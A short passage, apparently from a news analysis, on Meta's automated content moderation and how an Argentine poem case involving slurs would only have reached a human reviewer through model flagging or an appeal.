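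Software has much more difficulty detecting whether a post raises a dispute about values, and Meta hasn't explained how its systems will identify complex cases. The Argentine poem case involved one removed image and one strike, so its consequences would not have qualified it for human review. A person would have seen it only if the model had identified that the slurs might be allowed, or if the user had appealed and the appeal had gone to a human reviewer.
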